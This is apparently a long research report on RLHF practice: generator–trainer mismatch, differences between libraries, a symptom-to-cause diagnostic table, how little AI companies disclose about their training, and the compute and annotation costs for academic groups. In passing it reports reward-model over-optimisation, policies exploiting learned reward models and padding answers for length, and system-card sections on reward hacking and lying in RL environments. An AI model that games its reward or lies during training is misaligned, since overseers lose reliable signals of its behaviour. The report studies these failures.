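One fix multiplies each token's term by the mismatch ratio, capped so that extreme values don't dominate, and another discards tokens or answers whose mismatch is too large. The VeXact team found a combination of existing corrections that stayed close to the exact generator's results. These corrections are incomplete in principle, because the mismatch ratio adjusts the probability of the next token but not that of having reached that point in the text. Removing the mismatch at its source avoids this problem, though VeXact loses some speed by doing so. In 2025, Qi, Liu and colleagues proposed switching to the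 number format FP16, which rounds more finely than the usual BF16. For mixture-of-experts models, where the generator and trainer can send a token to different experts, Chang and colleagues record the generator's routing and make the trainer repeat it.

Compressing the generator to save memory can widen the gap. Verma accepts a compression method only if the KL divergence from the uncompressed generator stays below 0.05 per token. Storing weights and activations in 8 bits passed, at 0.0055. An 8-bit format for the generator's cache of earlier tokens failed, at 7.61, and was slightly slower than no compression.

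All of these measurements come from RLVR. A learned reward model doesn't remove the mismatch, but RLHF usually has shorter answers and a stronger KL penalty, so the damage may be smaller.

### Different libraries, nominally equal settings

Two libraries can compute different updates with the same hyperparameters. One reason is that they may average the loss over tokens differently. Lambert describes three common averaging rules. For a batch with one answer of 50 tokens and one of 500, and a maximum length of 1,000, they give each token the following weights.

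| Averaging rule | Token in the short answer | Token in the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Within each answer, then across answers (standard in GRPO) | 0.0100 | 0.0010 |
| Across all tokens (*DAPO*) | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| By the maximum length (Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The AdamW optimiser largely cancels a change in overall scale, but not the tenfold difference between short and long answers under the first rule. Sources give conflicting advice on which rule to use. Verma's first fix for answers that grow longer without becoming more accurate is to average within each answer, whereas *DAPO* moved away from that rule.

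Verma traces differences between libraries to this setting and to whether the code divides advantages by their standard deviation, and recommends recording both. Libraries also differ in constants that few users look up. Lambert gives 0.5 to 1 as the typical range for the multiplier on the value model's loss, but TRL used 0.1, which Lin and colleagues discovered only by reading its source code. Some combinations of features fail silently. In one that Verma lists, TRL and vLLM share a GPU, vLLM releases its memory between uses, and the model doesn't learn.

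Neither author ran the same experiment in several libraries with matched settings, so these reports show that the code differs, but not how much final quality differs. A group that switches libraries can run one recorded batch through both, as Huang, Liu and von Werra did with OpenAI's program, and compare the losses before training.

### Reproducing a failure on a smaller model

Some failures appear only after days of training, so each attempt to diagnose them takes a lot of compute. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis*, remove most of a model's experts to build a proxy that needs less compute. They group experts that behave alike, keep the most used one from each group, and leave the rest of the architecture unchanged.

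For DeepSeek-V3.2, this reduced the hardware from 512 accelerators to 64 and the compute per training step from 426.7 accelerator-hours to 12.8. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model needed 8 accelerators instead of 16, and less than half the accelerator-hours per step. The smaller models are much less capable. The smaller DeepSeek model solved 58.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 95% for the original.

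The team deliberately introduced two faults, lowering the precision of a calculation in the generator and switching off the policy's updates. On the Qwen model, the original and its stand-in reacted in the same direction both times. The test without updates is easy to pass, because no model improves without them. The precision test is more useful, but it involves a known fault, which is a simpler case than an unexplained collapse.

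A small stand-in model can also have failures of its own, as the over-optimised 1-billion-parameter summarisers did. If the small model reproduces the original failure, the group can test fixes on it with less compute. If it doesn't, the original may still have a fault that depends on its size.

### From symptoms to causes

Case reports are weak evidence of how common a failure is or how well a warning sign predicts it. Lin and colleagues saw the value model's loss jump around the time of a collapse, but a researcher also needs to know how often it jumps in runs that survive. Suppose 10% of runs collapse, and the loss jumps in 90% of those and in 30% of healthy runs. Only a quarter of the runs with a jump would collapse, so restarting after every jump would mostly interrupt healthy runs.

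Reported remedies have the same weakness, because people usually change a setting when a run is at its worst, and some runs would have recovered anyway. Companies mostly publish the runs that worked, while Verma's book collects the ones that broke, so counting cases in either source would give a misleading failure rate. Lambert gives healthy ranges for several curves but calls them illustrative. One range is 5% to 30% of tokens clipped, yet OpenAI's original 2019 program clipped only 0.46% in the test described earlier. The table below therefore lists things to check first, and the causes still need testing.

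| Symptom | Likely causes | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises but answers get worse | Over-optimisation; a reversed sign | Read twenty answers from the newest checkpoint |
| Reward drops suddenly and answers break off | PPO collapse; a failing value model | The value model's loss in the preceding steps |
| Reward is flat from the start | All answers to a prompt score alike; the SFT model never stops; updates don't reach the policy | The spread of scores within each prompt, the share of unfinished answers, and whether the weights change |
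| No tokens are ever clipped | One update per batch, which is harmless; outdated probabilities used as current ones | The number of updates per batch |
| Many tokens are clipped at the first update | Dropout; a sampling temperature applied in only one place; a mismatch between generator and trainer | Both programs' probabilities for one recorded batch |
| Reward falls while the KL divergence from the previous policy stays flat | A mismatch between generator and trainer | The largest gap for any single token, as well as the average |
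| Answers become nearly identical within tens of steps | Learning rate too high; upper clipping limit too low | A short run at a tenth of the learning rate |
| Reward levels off and quality then declines | Normalised advantages amplifying noise; a constant learning rate | A restart from the best checkpoint at a lower rate |
| Answers grow but don't improve | A reward model that favours length; the rule for averaging over tokens | The reward model's accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is better |
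| Results change after switching libraries | Different averaging, normalisation or placement of the KL penalty | The loss each library computes for the same recorded batch |

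## What AI companies disclose about their training

A team that wants to rebuild a company's RLHF model needs to know the stages of training, what each stage optimised, and the settings, code and computing power used. It also needs the human comparisons, the annotators' instructions, the reward model and, ideally, an account of failed runs. OpenAI published much of this for InstructGPT in 2022, but the documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now release with their models contain very little of it.

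### From research papers to system cards

Disclosure began to decline in March 2023, a year after the InstructGPT paper. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI confirmed that it had used RLHF but withheld the model's size, the hardware, the compute, and details of how it built the dataset and trained the model, citing competition and safety. It also acknowledged that vague instructions to labellers can cause unwanted behaviour, but did not publish its instructions.

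Other companies kept publishing detailed papers on models whose weights they released, such as Meta's *Llama 2* paper in July 2023 and DeepSeek's R1 report in 2025. The table compares these documents with Tülu 3, the open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI.

| | InstructGPT (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) | Llama 2 (2023) | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Tülu 3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | All | In outline | All | All | All |
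| Objectives | Formulas | No | Formulas | Formulas | Formulas |
| Preference data | Amounts, sample prompts | No | Amounts | Amounts | Released |
| Annotator instructions | Long extracts | No | Summary | A model labelled the helpfulness pairs | A model did the labelling; prompts released |
| Reward model | Described | One type, in outline | Described | Described | Released |
| Hyperparameters | Most | No | Most | Most, after eight months | All |
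| Training code | No | No | No | No | Released |
| Compute | Yes | No | For pretraining | Yes | In part |
| Failed attempts | Several | No | A few | Two approaches | A section of the paper |

Meta's Llama 2 paper gives the penalty coefficient β as 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. It also reports that Meta standardized the reward model's scores before subtracting the penalty, so other groups can use the same values on a comparable scale. Meta did not release its roughly 1.4 million comparisons, however, so those groups would have to use a reward model trained on other people's judgements.

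DeepSeek's first R1 report, in January 2025, left out most of the settings for reinforcement learning. The peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature* that September, supplied many of them. In R1's first reinforcement learning stage, the clipping range ε was 10, whereas most PPO and GRPO code uses about 0.2. DeepSeek explained that too low a limit cuts off the gradient for many tokens, while too high a limit can make training unstable. The *DAPO* team had only the January version when they settled on an upper limit of 0.28. They trained a different model, so 10 might not have suited it, but if they had seen DeepSeek's value, they would have known to search much further from the default.

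The later version also reports that DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead the policy to exploit the learned reward model. Without this disclosure, an outside group could have discovered the problem only by running the stage for too long.

### What the 2026 documents contain

Companies now describe their models mainly in system cards, long documents about risks and capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than 70 pages, but its section on data and training, which starts on page 6, is less than two pages long.

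The European Union requires AI companies to complete a form about their training data, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. OpenAI ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest of three ranges. It listed Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and synthetic data from its own models GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. It also reported using conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' privacy settings, and paying experienced professionals to create examples of real office work.

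This is much more than the single sentence about data in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), which listed public, partner, user and trainer data as sources. But the EU form does not separate pretraining from post-training, and its middle range for text is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI used ten thousand human comparisons or ten million, or whether it still trains a reward model on them. The form has no fields for objectives, hyperparameters or compute.

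Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is over 200 pages long. Its introduction has a few paragraphs on training, mostly about web crawling, and one sentence on the aim of post-training, which is to make the model behave according to the values in Claude's constitution. Another paragraph says that crowd workers help with "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences in the training section of the next card. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

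Anthropic publishes its constitution, which is the nearest thing in these documents to annotator instructions. A research group could write its own guidelines from it, but would still not know how Anthropic turned the text into rewards or what annotators did when two of the constitution's values conflicted. The card also has a review of training data, about seven pages long, with headings on reward hacking and on lying in reinforcement learning environments. Anthropic therefore discloses more about what went wrong during training than about the training method.

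In its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google names its own chips as the training hardware and mentions reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data, but likewise gives no amounts or settings.

System cards contain fewer formulas than research papers because they serve a different purpose. Companies still publish research on particular methods, such as the experiments by Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI, but those papers describe controlled comparisons. An academic who wants to know how a company trained the model that people use has only the system card and the EU form.

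### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures disclosure more broadly. It is the third edition of an annual index led from Stanford University, and it scores companies on 100 indicators of whether they have disclosed specific information. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use after release. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13, and gave each company a chance to clarify its practices.

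The average score was 40.69. IBM received 95, the highest score in any edition, and xAI and Midjourney each received 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba release model weights but averaged 30, so releasing weights did not guarantee openness about anything else.

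The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the three editions differ in several ways.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Indicators | Who supplied the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original | Index team |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Original | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Revised | Seven companies; the Index team for the other six |

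Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added indicators for 2025 and made several others harder to meet. The mix of companies also changed, and two of the newcomers had the lowest scores. Fewer companies took part, too. In 2024, companies' own reports made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists only seven company reports, and Anthropic and DeepSeek are among the six companies that did not send one.

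Some of the decline is probably real. Six companies that were scored in both years lost points, ranging from 2 for Amazon to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral, so the newcomers can't explain all of it. Changed indicators could still account for part of those losses. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not for its 2025 model. This is the clearest evidence that companies are disclosing less, since it doesn't depend on scoring. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared yet.

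The total score is a poor guide for someone trying to rebuild an RLHF pipeline. Three indicators cover methods: whether the company discloses all the stages of development, whether it describes the objective of each stage, and whether it releases code that lets others train and run the model. None of the 100 indicators explicitly covers hyperparameters. A company could satisfy the indicators on stages and objectives by writing that it used SFT, then a reward model trained on comparisons, then PPO, without disclosing any of the values in the fourteen-row PPO table.

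Other indicators do help with reproduction. They cover the sources of new human-generated data, the instructions for producing it, the pay and location of the workers, and whether outsiders could replicate the data. Another covers total compute including experiments, which would show how much searching preceded the final run. Together with the three on methods and those on the final run's compute and hardware, about ten of the 100 indicators are directly relevant to a reproduction, so a company could miss all of them and still score about 90.

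### Recipes that are fully open

The Allen Institute for AI released the training data, code, settings and intermediate models for Tülu 3 and later for Olmo 3. This lets a researcher change one stage of either model's training and keep the rest the same, which is impossible with the commercial models in the table above. The Tülu 3 paper also has a section on approaches that did not work well enough to use.

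But neither recipe replaces the missing human data. GPT-4o, a language model, judged the answers in Tülu 3's new preference pairs. Olmo 3's pairs combine a preferred answer from a large model with a rejected answer from a much smaller one, on the assumption that the larger model's answer would usually be better. Both methods use far less human labour than InstructGPT did. They suit research on algorithms, but researchers can't use the resulting data to study how annotators' disagreements or instructions affect a model, because no annotator made the comparisons.

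*Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes a newer example, Snowball, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 2 billion of its 67 billion parameters for each token. Snowball comes from Marin, an openly run project with researchers at Open Athena and Stanford University. Marin's GitHub and Discord contain all the information needed to reproduce the model.

The project trained more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball and recorded the data, code, experiments and design decisions for each. The released model descends from 14 of them through SFT, RLVR, final-token preference optimization (another way of training on preferences) and merging. Most versions did worse than earlier ones on at least some benchmarks. A company's paper usually describes only the finished model or the path that led to it, whereas Marin's record also includes the abandoned branches. Researchers could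 use such a record to work out how often a given change fails, which they can't do from published successes and collected failure reports.

Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. On the project's own benchmarks, its average rank among its peers was 8.13, compared with 8.93 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, released in August 2025 (lower is better). The difference is not statistically significant, which would require a gap of 4.14 ranks. When the comparison adjusted for computing power, Snowball ranked first, but its lead over the second model was not significant either.

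These figures suggest that lack of computing power explains some of the gap. Feuer also blames immature open software for reinforcement learning and a shortage of good public data, and notes that other new laboratories buy private datasets and build their own software. Openness also brought substantial contributions from researchers outside the two institutions for the first time in Marin's history, including a method for training better terminal agents and work on the reinforcement learning software.

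Marin's recipe for Snowball does not include reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, so the project offers little help to RLHF researchers studying over-optimisation or value models. For those topics, the best open starting point is still the summarisation pipeline by Huang and colleagues, which is small and uses older models but includes every stage.

### The shortage of public data

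*There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) explains why open projects struggle to find data. Pretraining needs documents, and people had already put huge numbers of them online for other reasons. About 60% of GPT-3's training data came from Common Crawl. Reinforcement learning needs tasks, which are much harder to collect. Each task requires an environment the model can act in, a statement of what someone wants, tools, and a grader that judges the result, and most human work leaves no record of this kind.

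Software is the main exception, because programmers keep old versions of their code, describe problems in writing and write tests. Even so, few of these records become usable tasks. SWE-bench, a test of whether models can fix real software faults, began with about 90,000 proposed changes from 12 projects. Only 11,407 had a clear description of the problem and a matching test, and only 2,294 of those would run, about 2.5% of the original number. OpenAI then hired 93 programmers to check 1,699 of these tasks. They flagged more than two thirds for serious faults, and the final set contained 500. A later audit found that about a sixth of the 500 were also broken.

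A flawed task does more harm in training than in a test, because the model learns from it. If the grader rejects correct solutions, the model becomes less likely to write them. An academic group that builds its own tasks therefore needs the resources to check them as well as collect them.

Hall writes for an organisation that builds open models and would benefit from shared data. Hall's argument fits agent training better than RLHF, because a preference comparison is a prompt, two answers and a choice, which can be stored and shared like any other document. Public collections of comparisons exist, such as the three that Amazon's Rufus-Air team considered.

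But stored comparisons are less reusable than they look, because the annotators judged answers from particular models and a newer policy may write quite different ones. Kutalev and Markoff ran into this mismatch with their first reward model. RLHF therefore mainly lacks comparisons that match the policy under study, and records of who made them and under what instructions.

### How secrecy adds to sensitivity

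An unreported hyperparameter does little harm if results hardly depend on it. Suppose a group tries random values from a plausible range for each unreported setting and wants a 95% chance that at least one run has good values for all of them. The number of runs it needs depends on how much of each range works.

| Missing settings | Half of each range works | A tenth of each range works |
|---|---|---|
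| One | 5 runs | 29 runs |
| Two | 11 runs | 299 runs |
| Three | 23 runs | 2,995 runs |

If a company published one of the three missing values, the group would save 12 runs in the first case and about 2,700 in the second. The calculation assumes that the settings are independent and that a run shows only success or failure. Real searches usually need fewer runs, because a researcher can see partial progress and start from values that worked for others. Partial progress is hardest to see when training collapses outright, which is also when the range of workable values is likely to be narrow.

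The earlier experiments suggest that some omissions matter much more than others. If a paper on robot tasks like those of Andrychowicz and colleagues left out the clipping range, few readers would need it. But the runs by Zheng and colleagues were very sensitive to the limit on the entropy bonus, so readers of a report that left it out would face a long search for a workable value or a failed run.

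A long search also makes a successful reproduction less convincing, because a group that keeps searching until it matches a company's figure may only have found a lucky seed. With a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, the best of 29 runs with equally good settings would score about 4 points above their average. Testing the best setting again with new seeds would help rule this out, but it takes more runs.

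Researchers can find a learning rate that works by trying several, but they can't recover preference data this way, because no training run shows how a particular contractor would have ranked two answers. For most purposes, they don't need the original rankings and can collect new ones in the same way. To do that, they need to know the annotators' instructions, the kinds of prompts and how the annotators were chosen. A group that didn't know that InstructGPT's contractors put helpfulness first might ask its own annotators to put truthfulness first, and changing β would not correct the difference.

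Withholding the data also makes the published settings less useful, because the best settings can change with the preference dataset, as Mahadik and colleagues found for DPO. If a company publishes its learning rate and β but withholds its preference comparisons, those values may be wrong for any data that readers can obtain. Training code released without data is more useful than the settings alone, since it usually contains the settings along with implementation details such as how padding is handled, but it also reflects choices made for particular data.

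### Reasons for keeping recipes private

Competition is the most plausible reason for withholding a recipe. A company that needed thousands of runs to find good settings would save its rivals much of that work by publishing them. Yet secrecy hinders academics more than rivals, because a large company can afford a search of 29 runs and can hire people who already know which settings work. Wan and colleagues found that the three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Disclosure can therefore be compatible with a commercial strategy, though customers who have to account for the software they buy may reward openness more than users of a consumer chatbot do.

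Legal risk is a good explanation for companies' secrecy about their data. Wan and colleagues mention ongoing copyright cases and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in one of them. A detailed list of sources could help a claimant prove that a company copied a particular work, and training conversations can contain users' private information. Neither concern applies to a learning rate or an averaging rule, and both apply only weakly to annotator instructions, which a company writes itself.

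The risk of misuse is harder to assess. A complete recipe could help someone train a capable model without safeguards, and a released reward model could help an attacker search for harmful answers that the reward model scores too highly. These risks grow with the model's capability, so they are a stronger reason to withhold the recipe for a leading model than for a small research model. A company could still publish its annotator instructions, or an ablation on a small model, without helping attackers much.

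OpenAI has extended the safety argument to its models' outputs. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, treats distillation (training one model on another's answers) as a safety problem and defends protecting exact reasoning traces on cybersecurity grounds. Academics commonly use another model's answers as a substitute for missing data. Hugging Face could collect R1's worked solutions for Open-R1 because DeepSeek let users see R1's reasoning. The same workaround would yield only final answers from a model that hides its reasoning.

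### Proposals for disclosure

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed case for disclosure in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that outsiders need information about training to judge whether RLHF has made a system safe. A developer can choose unrepresentative annotators or train a seriously flawed reward model, and a short test of the finished model may not reveal either problem.

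"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2023) proposes that developers describe their pretraining data, how they selected and trained annotators, how they chose examples for feedback, what kind of feedback they collected and how they checked its quality. For the reward model, developers would report the loss function, how they handled disagreement between annotators, and evaluation results. For the finished policy, they would report audits, expected failures and plans for monitoring it after release.

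The list suits an auditor better than someone trying to reproduce the training, since it doesn't centre on learning rates or clipping ranges. But it covers much of what an academic group can't discover by trying different settings. If a company described its annotators, instructions and quality checks, another group could collect comparable data and then tune the settings itself. Publishing the description would also carry less legal risk than releasing the data, because it need not include any user's conversation.

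The proposal's weakness is that outsiders couldn't easily check such a description. A company might describe its written instructions accurately but omit informal guidance that annotators received later. Releasing even a thousand sample comparisons would allow a rough check. Another group could have its own annotators judge the same pairs using the published instructions, then measure how often their choices matched the original ones. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so a much lower rate between the two groups would suggest that the written instructions were incomplete. With a thousand independent pairs, an agreement rate near 73% would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

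### What the law makes public

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, such as the form OpenAI completed for GPT-6 Astra. They must also prepare confidential technical documentation for regulators that covers the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model optimises for, and the compute used. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation, and companies that build products on a model receive a smaller set of information. Researchers have no general right to the documentation or to the smaller set.

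The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, provides a standard form for the documentation. OpenAI has signed the code. Signatories agree to keep the form up to date and to supply it when the authorities ask, but the code only encourages them to consider publishing parts of it. In the 2025 Index, signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, and Wan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to disclosures about how people may use the models.

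The Act exempts free and open-source models from the documentation requirement unless they pose a systemic risk, though their developers must still publish the summary of training content. The exemption spares small open projects some work but doesn't affect what the public learns about the largest commercial models.

In the United States, California has the most relevant rules. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes the model's intended uses and a summary of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and they may remove trade secrets from what they publish. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets.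 Neither law requires a company to publish its training objectives, hyperparameters or annotator instructions.

The most useful description of a commercial model's training may therefore be one that only a regulator can request. If companies published the EU documentation form, academics would learn the main stages of training and what the model optimises for, which would answer two of the Index's three questions about methods. They would still have to search for hyperparameter settings and collect their own preference comparisons.

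## What RLHF costs an academic group

A group that lacks part of a recipe has to spend GPU time searching for it, but first it has to fit the models into the memory of the GPUs it can use. A 7-billion-parameter model, the size used in several of the studies above, is a good test case because it is near the limit of what many university machines can train.

### Memory

In the usual setup, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes of memory: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 4 for each of the two running averages that Adam keeps. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs 112 GB if it is being trained and 14 GB if it is frozen.

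| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference, reward model | 252 GB | 43 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward model | 140 GB | 29 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 126 GB | 15 GB |

DPO can run with 112 GB of memory. Its training answers are fixed in advance, so a group can compute the reference model's probabilities once, save them and unload that model.

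Four A100 GPUs with 80 GB each have enough memory for PPO, with 68 GB to spare. Four of the less expensive A6000s, with 48 GB each, have 192 GB in total, enough for GRPO or DPO but not PPO. Dropping the value model makes full training possible on the A6000s, regardless of which algorithm would perform best with more hardware.

The last column shows the effect of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Samyani and Jozdien used in their reproduction. LoRA freezes each weight matrix *W* and adds *sBA* to it, where *B* and *A* are thin trained matrices and *s* is a fixed scale. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while *B* and *A* at rank 16 have 131,072 in total. Applying LoRA at this rank to the weight matrices in every layer of Meta's original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gives about 40 million trained parameters, which take 0.64 GB at 16 bytes each. The policy then needs little more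 memory than the 14 GB for its frozen weights. Switching off the addition turns the policy back into the SFT model, so the reference model takes no extra memory.

If the reward model is also a LoRA adapter on the same base model, all four PPO models can share one copy of the frozen weights, and the total falls to about 15 GB.

None of these figures includes the working memory for each batch. While LLaMA-7B generates text, it stores about half a megabyte for every token in the sequence. That comes to 17 GB for 64 texts of 500 tokens, and nearly 11 GB for a single 20,480-token solution, a length that *DAPO* allowed. LoRA doesn't reduce this memory. It also saves much less time than memory, because every token still passes through all 7 billion parameters.

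LoRA adds its own settings, including the rank and the scale, and a group that switches to it may need to retune the learning rate. Samyani and Jozdien used 4 × 10⁻⁵ with LoRA, while Zheng and colleagues trained all of their policy's parameters at a rate eighty times lower. The two projects also used different models and algorithms, so LoRA may explain only part of the gap.

### The cost of a search

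Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran PPO on LLaMA-7B with LoRA and 8-bit weights. They had two workstations, one with four A6000s and one with eight A40s, and each PPO run took 12 to 18 hours on two GPUs. Training a reward model took another one to six hours, depending on the dataset.

At 15 hours, a run costs 30 GPU-hours. Trying three values for each of five settings in every combination takes 3⁵ = 243 runs.

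| Plan | Runs | GPU-hours | Time on four GPUs | Rent at $1.86 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run from known settings | 1 | 30 | 15 hours | $56 |
| Known settings, five seeds | 5 | 150 | 2 days | $280 |
| Twenty random settings | 20 | 600 | 6 days | $1,100 |
| Full grid | 243 | 7,290 | 76 days | $13,600 |
| Full grid, three seeds each | 729 | 21,870 | 228 days | $40,700 |

The rental price comes from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which puts the cost of reserving eight A100s from Amazon for five years at about $650,000. Prices change, and short rentals usually cost more per hour than long reservations. At $3 an hour, one run would cost $90 and the full grid nearly $22,000. An A100 is also faster than the GPUs in the two workstations, so it would probably need fewer hours than the table lists. At any hourly price, the full grid costs 243 times as much as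 a single run, so a complete recipe that makes the grid unnecessary reduces the cost by that factor.

Few groups would run the full grid. Trying twenty random settings costs 8% as much and has an 88% chance of including at least one from the best tenth. Singhal and colleagues found that the KL coefficient and the batch size mattered most for stable training, so a group could search those two first. They also found that doubling the number of steps generally brought no improvement.

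These runs are small: in 200 steps of 64 answers, the policy writes 12,800 answers, compared with a million in the summarisation pipeline of Huang and colleagues. At the same speed per answer, a million would take about 2,500 GPU-hours, a third of the whole grid. Reddit summaries would take less time because they are shorter than the answers in this study. Even so, a group that copies a published recipe should work out the number of answers before it assumes that it has enough compute for one run.

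Judging the results also costs money. Singhal and colleagues paid OpenAI about $3.50 per 100 comparisons by simulated annotators, or $17.50 for the 500 test answers they used per model. Judging all 243 runs this way would cost about $4,250, nearly a third of the GPU rent. Each win rate would still be imprecise, since a 58% win rate on 500 answers has a standard error of 2.2 points.

### The hardware academics have

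In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. One in ten had access to H100s, then the newest type. At one American liberal arts college, the only hardware was a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s, gaming GPUs with 24 GB of memory each.

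A group that has a few GPUs may still have to wait to use them. One respondent waited up to two or three days for an allocation, and another said that waits were much longer before deadlines. For 41% of respondents, the institution's cluster couldn't run one job across several machines, so each job was limited to the GPUs in one machine. This limit matters most for PPO, which needs 252 GB of memory.

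Renting is rarely an option, because 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Buying also tends to be better value. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 in 2024. Excluding electricity and staff, that made it better value than the five-year reservation if it was in use at least about a third of the time. However, it is difficult to raise the whole sum at once.

The survey was small, and Khandelwal's team recruited respondents by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels. Two larger studies of published papers point to a similar scale. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang et al., 2025) examined 5,889 papers accepted at eight conferences from 2022 to 2024 and again found a median of four GPUs. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao et al., 2026) covered 13,921 papers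 from three language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among the 2025 papers that gave a number, 35.9% used one or two GPUs and 11.7% used nine or more. The median 2025 paper's hardware had a theoretical speed equal to four A100s, about 14 times the 2020 median.

Both studies include papers from companies, and both depend on what researchers chose to report. Only 38.5% of the papers in Chen and colleagues' study gave both the type and the number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors and could compare their answers with the published figures for 140 papers. The author had used more GPUs than the paper stated in 46.4% of cases and fewer in 15%. Some respondents said they had used the extra GPUs for experiments they left out of the paper. Readers who budget from published figures will therefore tend to underestimate what they need, especially for the search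 that came before the reported runs.

The median project in that survey lasted 123 days. A full grid of small PPO runs would take 76 of those days on a typical four-GPU allocation.

Public computing resources fill part of the gap. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) describes a $35 million award that the US National Science Foundation made in September 2026 for an operations center for the National AI Research Resource, a shared national facility. How it will work is still under discussion, and current funding for ACCESS, an existing shared computing program, runs out in 2027. In Switzerland, a national initiative planned to give universities 10,000 H100 GPUs, which shows how much a researcher's options depend on where they work.

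### Human and simulated preferences

RLHF also needs comparisons, and human ones can cost more than the computing. If an annotator is paid $20 an hour and takes three minutes to read two long answers and choose one, each comparison costs $1. A dataset the size of WebGPT, a public set of 19,600 human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions, would then cost $19,600, more than the rent for the full grid. At the 3.5 cents per comparison that Singhal's team paid, a language model could label the same pairs for about $690.

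Dubois and colleagues tested this substitution in 2023 with AlpacaFarm, a simulator that prompts language models to act as annotators. Its labels cost roughly a fiftieth as much as those from crowd workers, and training methods ranked much the same on simulated preferences as on human ones. Dubois and colleagues deliberately made the simulated annotators inconsistent, by varying the prompts and reversing a quarter of the labels at random, because training on cleaner labels did not reproduce the over-optimisation they saw with human data. A group that studies over-optimisation with one very consistent AI judge might therefore miss it.

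Random errors are fairly cheap to overcome. If people prefer one answer 60% to 40%, randomly reversing a quarter of the labels changes this to 55% to 45%. The margin is half as large, so measuring it equally well takes about four times as many comparisons, but at a fiftieth of the price these still cost far less. More labels do not help when the errors are all biased in the same direction.

Length is the best-documented example. Singhal and colleagues trained policies with PPO on three datasets and compared the rewards of answers of similar length before and after training. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogue preferences, and 53% on questions from Stack Exchange. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only a target length. The simulated annotators preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model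 in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for the policy trained with the original reward model.

One control counts against the simplest explanation, that the judges favored longer answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens, against 118 for the length-only policy, but won only 48% of the time. PPO seems to have changed the writing in some way other than length, perhaps because the KL penalty ruled out padding by repetition. The win rate alone would have suggested that the policy had learned something about quality from the reward model, but a formula that scored only length did as well.

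The choice between human and AI labels depends on the research question. Simulated labels are usually good enough for comparing two algorithms on the same data, provided that the results also hold at equal length. They don't suit a study of how people disagree or what they value, because using them assumes the answer. Many projects in between can use AI labels for training and a few hundred human comparisons for the final test. At $1 each, 500 human comparisons would cost as much as nine PPO runs. Votes that people have already cast are a third source. The Stack Exchange pairs come from upvotes, so the 100,000 comparisons in that experiment needed no new annotators.

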